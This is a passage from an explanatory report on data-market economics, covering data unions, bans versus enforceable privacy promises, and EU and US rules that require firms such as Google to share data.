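Whether the market fails depends on the platform's aims. If the platform cares more about the merchant's profit than about consumers, it tells the merchant exactly what each consumer would pay. No consumer then gets a lower price because of another consumer's record, so the market allocates the records efficiently without regulation.

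A union could have a simpler use where there is only one buyer of data. In the earlier example, a buyer that paid three people 30 cents each turned down a fourth record worth 50 cents, because it would have had to pay all four people 40 cents, adding 70 cents to its bill. If a union set a minimum price of 40 cents, the buyer would already be paying the first three people that much, so it would buy the fourth record for an extra 40 cents. A minimum wage can raise employment in the same way when a town has only one employer. But if the union asked for 60 cents, the buyer would again refuse the fourth record.

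### Banning data sales, or enforcing promises about them

Regulators face a similar choice over shops that sell their customers' records. Dworczak and colleagues compare having no rules, banning such sales, and enforcing shops' promises about the records. If promises are enforced, a shop can sell one version of its product with privacy and a cheaper one without.

In the earlier example, two customers valued the product at $10 and $15, and would lose $1 and $3 if the shop sold their records. Suppose each record sells for $2.

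| | What the shop offers | Shop's revenue | $10 customer's gain | $15 customer's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | $10, private | $20 | $0 | $5 | $25 |
| No rules | $9, records sold | $22 | $0 | $3 | $25 |
| Enforceable promises | $9 with records sold, $12 private | $23 | $0 | $3 | $26 |

Enforceable promises give the highest total, because the shop sells only the record that is worth more than the privacy lost by selling it. But the $15 customer does better under the ban, where privacy comes at no extra charge. Dworczak and colleagues give a general test for cases where the customers who value the product most also mind data use most. Enforceable promises are at least as good as a ban for everyone only if the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. Here the private version costs $12 and the product would cost $10 under the ban, so the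 test fails.

If the customers who value the product most are also the ones who mind data use least, enforceable promises leave everyone at least as well off as a ban would.

### Access rules in Europe and the United States

No law follows any of these models closely, but several laws set terms on which a company must share its data. The table compares four of them.

| Rule | Who gets access | Data | Price | AI developers |
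| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Data Act | A third party chosen by the user of a connected product | Data the product generates | Reasonable compensation, or cost alone for smaller firms | Yes, if the user asks |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Search engines that pass an audit | Google's queries, rankings, clicks and views | Added cost of sharing, plus a limited return | Only if they offer search, and only to improve it |
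| US judgment against Google | Approved competitors in search | Parts of Google's index and records of user behaviour | Marginal cost | Yes, if they compete or plan to compete in search |
| EU rules for trading venues | Any customer | Prices and trades | Cost plus a reasonable margin, free after 15 minutes | Yes, on the same terms as others |

The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers products such as cars, tractors and industrial machines. A farmer can tell a tractor maker to send the tractor's data to a firm that predicts breakdowns. The farmer pays nothing, but the firm may have to pay the maker. Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2023, lets the fee include a margin and reflect what the maker spent collecting the data. If the recipient is a small or medium-sized firm or a non-profit research organisation, the fee can cover only the cost of making the data available.

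An AI developer can receive the data if the user asks for it, unless the developer is a "gatekeeper", a very large platform that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act. No recipient may use the data to build a competing product. The Data Act therefore opens the market for repairs and services but largely protects the maker's own business.

#### Google's search data in the EU

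The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Google's first offer attracted almost no customers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google released the data once a quarter, so records were 4.5 months old on average when they arrived. Google also left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in the previous 13 months. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

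In July 2026 the Commission set detailed terms, with sharing to start by January 2027. Google must supply records as quickly as it uses them, as far as that is technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after the search. Each recipient can have access for up to five years. The Commission intends these limits to push recipients to develop their own technology. A search engine can still learn a lot from week-old records about how people phrase ordinary questions, but little about today's news.

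To qualify, a search engine needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or have raised more than €50 million. It has to pass an independent audit before it receives any data. AI chatbots with a search function qualify, but they may not use the data to train general-purpose models, so the decision does not lower the price of training data.

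Google wanted to charge according to what the data was worth, and the Commission refused. The fee covers only the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the shared data, plus a return on the capital this requires. That return can't exceed Google's cost of capital, which removes the incentive to overspend. The fee normally excludes the cost of collecting the data. If Google can show that its own use of the data doesn't cover that cost, it may charge larger recipients an additional margin. The rule follows the distinction between data that a firm collects for its own business and data that it collects for sale.

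Recipients divide the recurring common costs equally each year, which could discourage them from signing up. Suppose these costs are €1 million and ten search engines would each pay up to €150,000. If all ten join, each pays €100,000 and gains. If each expects the others to stay out, it expects to pay the full €1 million and stays out too.

A fee based on cost also requires someone to check the costs. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, has asked who will verify the figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Recipients of the data have to undergo external audits at least once a year.

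Google objects mainly on privacy grounds. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argues that the decision would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). The Commission's method removes names, rare terms and exact times, and puts each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Google has appealed (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026).

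#### The American remedy and exchange data

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share parts of its search index and records of how users respond to results, but not advertising data. To qualify, competitors, which can include AI companies, must meet security standards and show that they plan to invest in search. Google must provide the data at marginal cost, so this rule too assumes that Google will keep collecting the data for its own use.

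Both sides have appealed, so the terms could still change. Enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google objects that enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond the judge's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). They have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

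The EU's rules for share and derivatives exchanges allow a higher fee than either search remedy. An exchange must sell its market data on a "reasonable commercial basis", so its fees must reflect the cost of producing and distributing the data but may include a reasonable margin. It must make the data free after 15 minutes. The rules therefore require the kind of cheap, delayed plan that a ban on tiered access would abolish. They set no special terms for AI developers, so a firm can train a model on old prices for free but must pay the exchange's fee if its model trades on live prices.
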